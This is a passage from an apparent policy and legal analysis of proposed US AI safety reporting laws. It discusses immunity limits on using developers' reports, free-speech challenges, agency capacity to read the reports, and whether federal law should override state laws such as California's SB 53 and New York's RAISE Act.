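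The limits have three exceptions. Agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce may use it to check compliance with the reporting duty. A company also remains liable for the underlying conduct if someone can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

In the hospital example, the lawyers could not use the March report or its drafts, but they could ask for the original test logs, because the developer did not create those solely for the report. The hospital would probably have known to ask for the logs anyway.

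A prosecutor who began investigating because of the report would be in a harder position. The bill does not define "independently". In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity must later show that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. If courts read the bill the same way, a developer could report early to make later evidence harder for prosecutors to use.

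Critics can fairly object that these limits would weaken enforcement. The FAA's promise not to use flight data against airlines has an exception for criminal or deliberate acts, but the bill has none. Suppose a company reports that its model can help people make nerve agents, then knowingly releases it without safeguards. Prosecutors could not show the jury that report, and would have to use test logs and emails to prove what the company knew.

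The ban on using information "to regulate" a developer is also hard to reconcile with the exception for preventing risks. If Commerce ordered the company to delay the release, it would be both regulating the company and acting to prevent a risk. The bill does not give Commerce a general power to block releases, so the order would have to rest on another law, and the company could argue that officials had learned of the danger only from its report.

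The protection covers cases against the developer but does not mention its employees, so an honest report might be used against the engineer who wrote it. European aviation law, by contrast, protects the individuals who report.

Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning from mistakes and for holding companies responsible. That is sensible for voluntary reports, but a company that must report needs less incentive. The bill would work better if it kept the ban on using the report as an admission, extended that protection to employees who report in good faith, and added an exception for deliberate wrongdoing.

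### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak or silence them. Hedger (2025) made this argument against the RAISE Act in *New York Senate Bill S6953B Veto Request*, on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. He objected to the requirement that developers describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm".

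Hedger relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in August 2024. A California law on children's online safety required companies to report whether their services might expose children to harmful material and how they would reduce the danger. The court held that this compelled companies to express opinions about potential harms, and it kept the requirement blocked. A month later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

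Both laws required companies to give views about controversial speech, whereas a report that a model broke into a test network in 30 of 100 attempts states a fact about a product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has more freedom to make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising, so the case does not settle the matter.

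A confidential report arguably raises no free-speech problem, because the company doesn't have to tell the public anything. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted roughly that argument in 2011, when it rejected an investment manager's claim that it had a right not to give its list of holdings to the securities regulator. The court ruled this way partly because the regulator would be the only audience.

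The Ninth Circuit was less receptive in the NetChoice case. When California pointed out that the reports on children's safety would be confidential, the court replied that the First Amendment could still apply to a requirement to write them. It cited the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, which struck down the rule requiring charities to report their donors even though the names were supposed to stay secret. But that case concerned freedom of association, and an AI company reporting a test score has no claim similar to that of donors who had reason to fear harassment if their names leaked.

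These rulings suggest that a duty to send test results to a regulator in confidence is easier to defend than a duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk. H.R. 9477 would mostly require developers to report facts, but they would also have to describe any "known or reasonably suspected" implications for national security or public safety. Such descriptions resemble the opinions that the Ninth Circuit objected to. Congress could remove this requirement with little loss, since officials can judge the implications themselves once they have the results.

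The public transparency reports that California and New York require are more vulnerable to the free-speech objection, which is serious for public statements of opinion but fairly weak for confidential test results. A state could still try to meet the strictest test by showing that its law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and often only the developer has the relevant information. A Ninth Circuit ruling also does not bind courts in New York, where Hedger hoped to stop the RAISE Act.

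### Whether agencies could use the reports

A warning is of little use to an official who can't tell whether it is serious. Khan says CAISI would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every major release. Agencies with relevant secret intelligence would also need security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not exist in usable form.

Writing the rules can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

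Part of the answer is that agencies learn by receiving reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait for better evidence. The study presents SB 53 as a way to collect that evidence and examines, among other questions, how officials should sort incoming reports.

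The study's contributors are a small example of the competition for expertise. After working on it, one author moved to California's emergency office, another moved to Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI. A state office is unlikely to match those companies' salaries. But a regulator would not need a large staff because there are only about five frontier developers, and Khan thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

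An agency that collects reports without reading them properly can do harm, because everyone else may assume it is dealing with the danger. When Congress creates a duty to report, it should therefore also fund people to read the reports. The shortage of experts is a weaker reason to have no duty at all, since the government would still lack experts and would also have less information.

### State laws or one federal law

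Hedger called AI a national matter and warned that a patchwork of state laws would be a "compliance nightmare". For incident reports, the patchwork is less severe than that suggests, because the state laws define a critical safety incident identically. A company could send California and New York almost the same text, though it would still have to meet the shorter deadline and track two sets of quarterly summaries. No state requires expedited reports of capability findings, so a federal law could not yet conflict with state law on that point.

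A better argument for federal reporting is that the federal government has the intelligence services and foreign contacts to respond if a model can help someone attack power stations in several states. Arnold and Llerena expect it to take the lead on such findings, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political standing. A single federal office could also compare results from all the developers. SIIA also wanted requirements to match those abroad, including the EU's Code of Practice.

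*How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that AI companies also opposed SB 53, a modest reporting bill, as a first step towards heavier regulation. Albergotti had heard that the White House saw the bill as another reason for a federal block on state AI laws. Anthropic, however, supported the bill. It told legislators that it would prefer federal rules but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

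The main danger of federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws, is that state duties could end before federal ones begin. OpenAI's plan would adopt the main elements of the state laws nationally and then block the states from regulating the same risks. Khan warns that Congress can override SB 53 in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop the tests that are supposed to replace it. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem because its first verifier reports might not arrive until 2029.

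Another risk is that a federal reporting duty may not last. Commerce's 2024 proposal relied on a presidential order. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposal but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. Congress did not, and the duty ended with the order. If Congress had already overridden state reporting laws in favour of that programme, no state duty would have remained to replace it.

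Congress could avoid the gap by leaving state duties in force until the equivalent federal reports start to arrive. SB 53 already allows something similar. California's emergency office may designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules if it is at least as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. H.R. 9477 is compatible with this approach because it contains no clause overriding state reporting duties and directs Commerce to avoid unnecessary duplication.

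Open-source developers have a separate objection to deadlines. The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the RAISE Act, said they could not feasibly meet the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, because the bill then covered unauthorised use of weights that a developer had already released. A developer cannot monitor thousands of copies on other people's computers. The final law is narrower, and access to the weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. These developers could more easily meet a duty to report capability findings, because it would apply to tests they run themselves, most of which they could run before releasing the weights.
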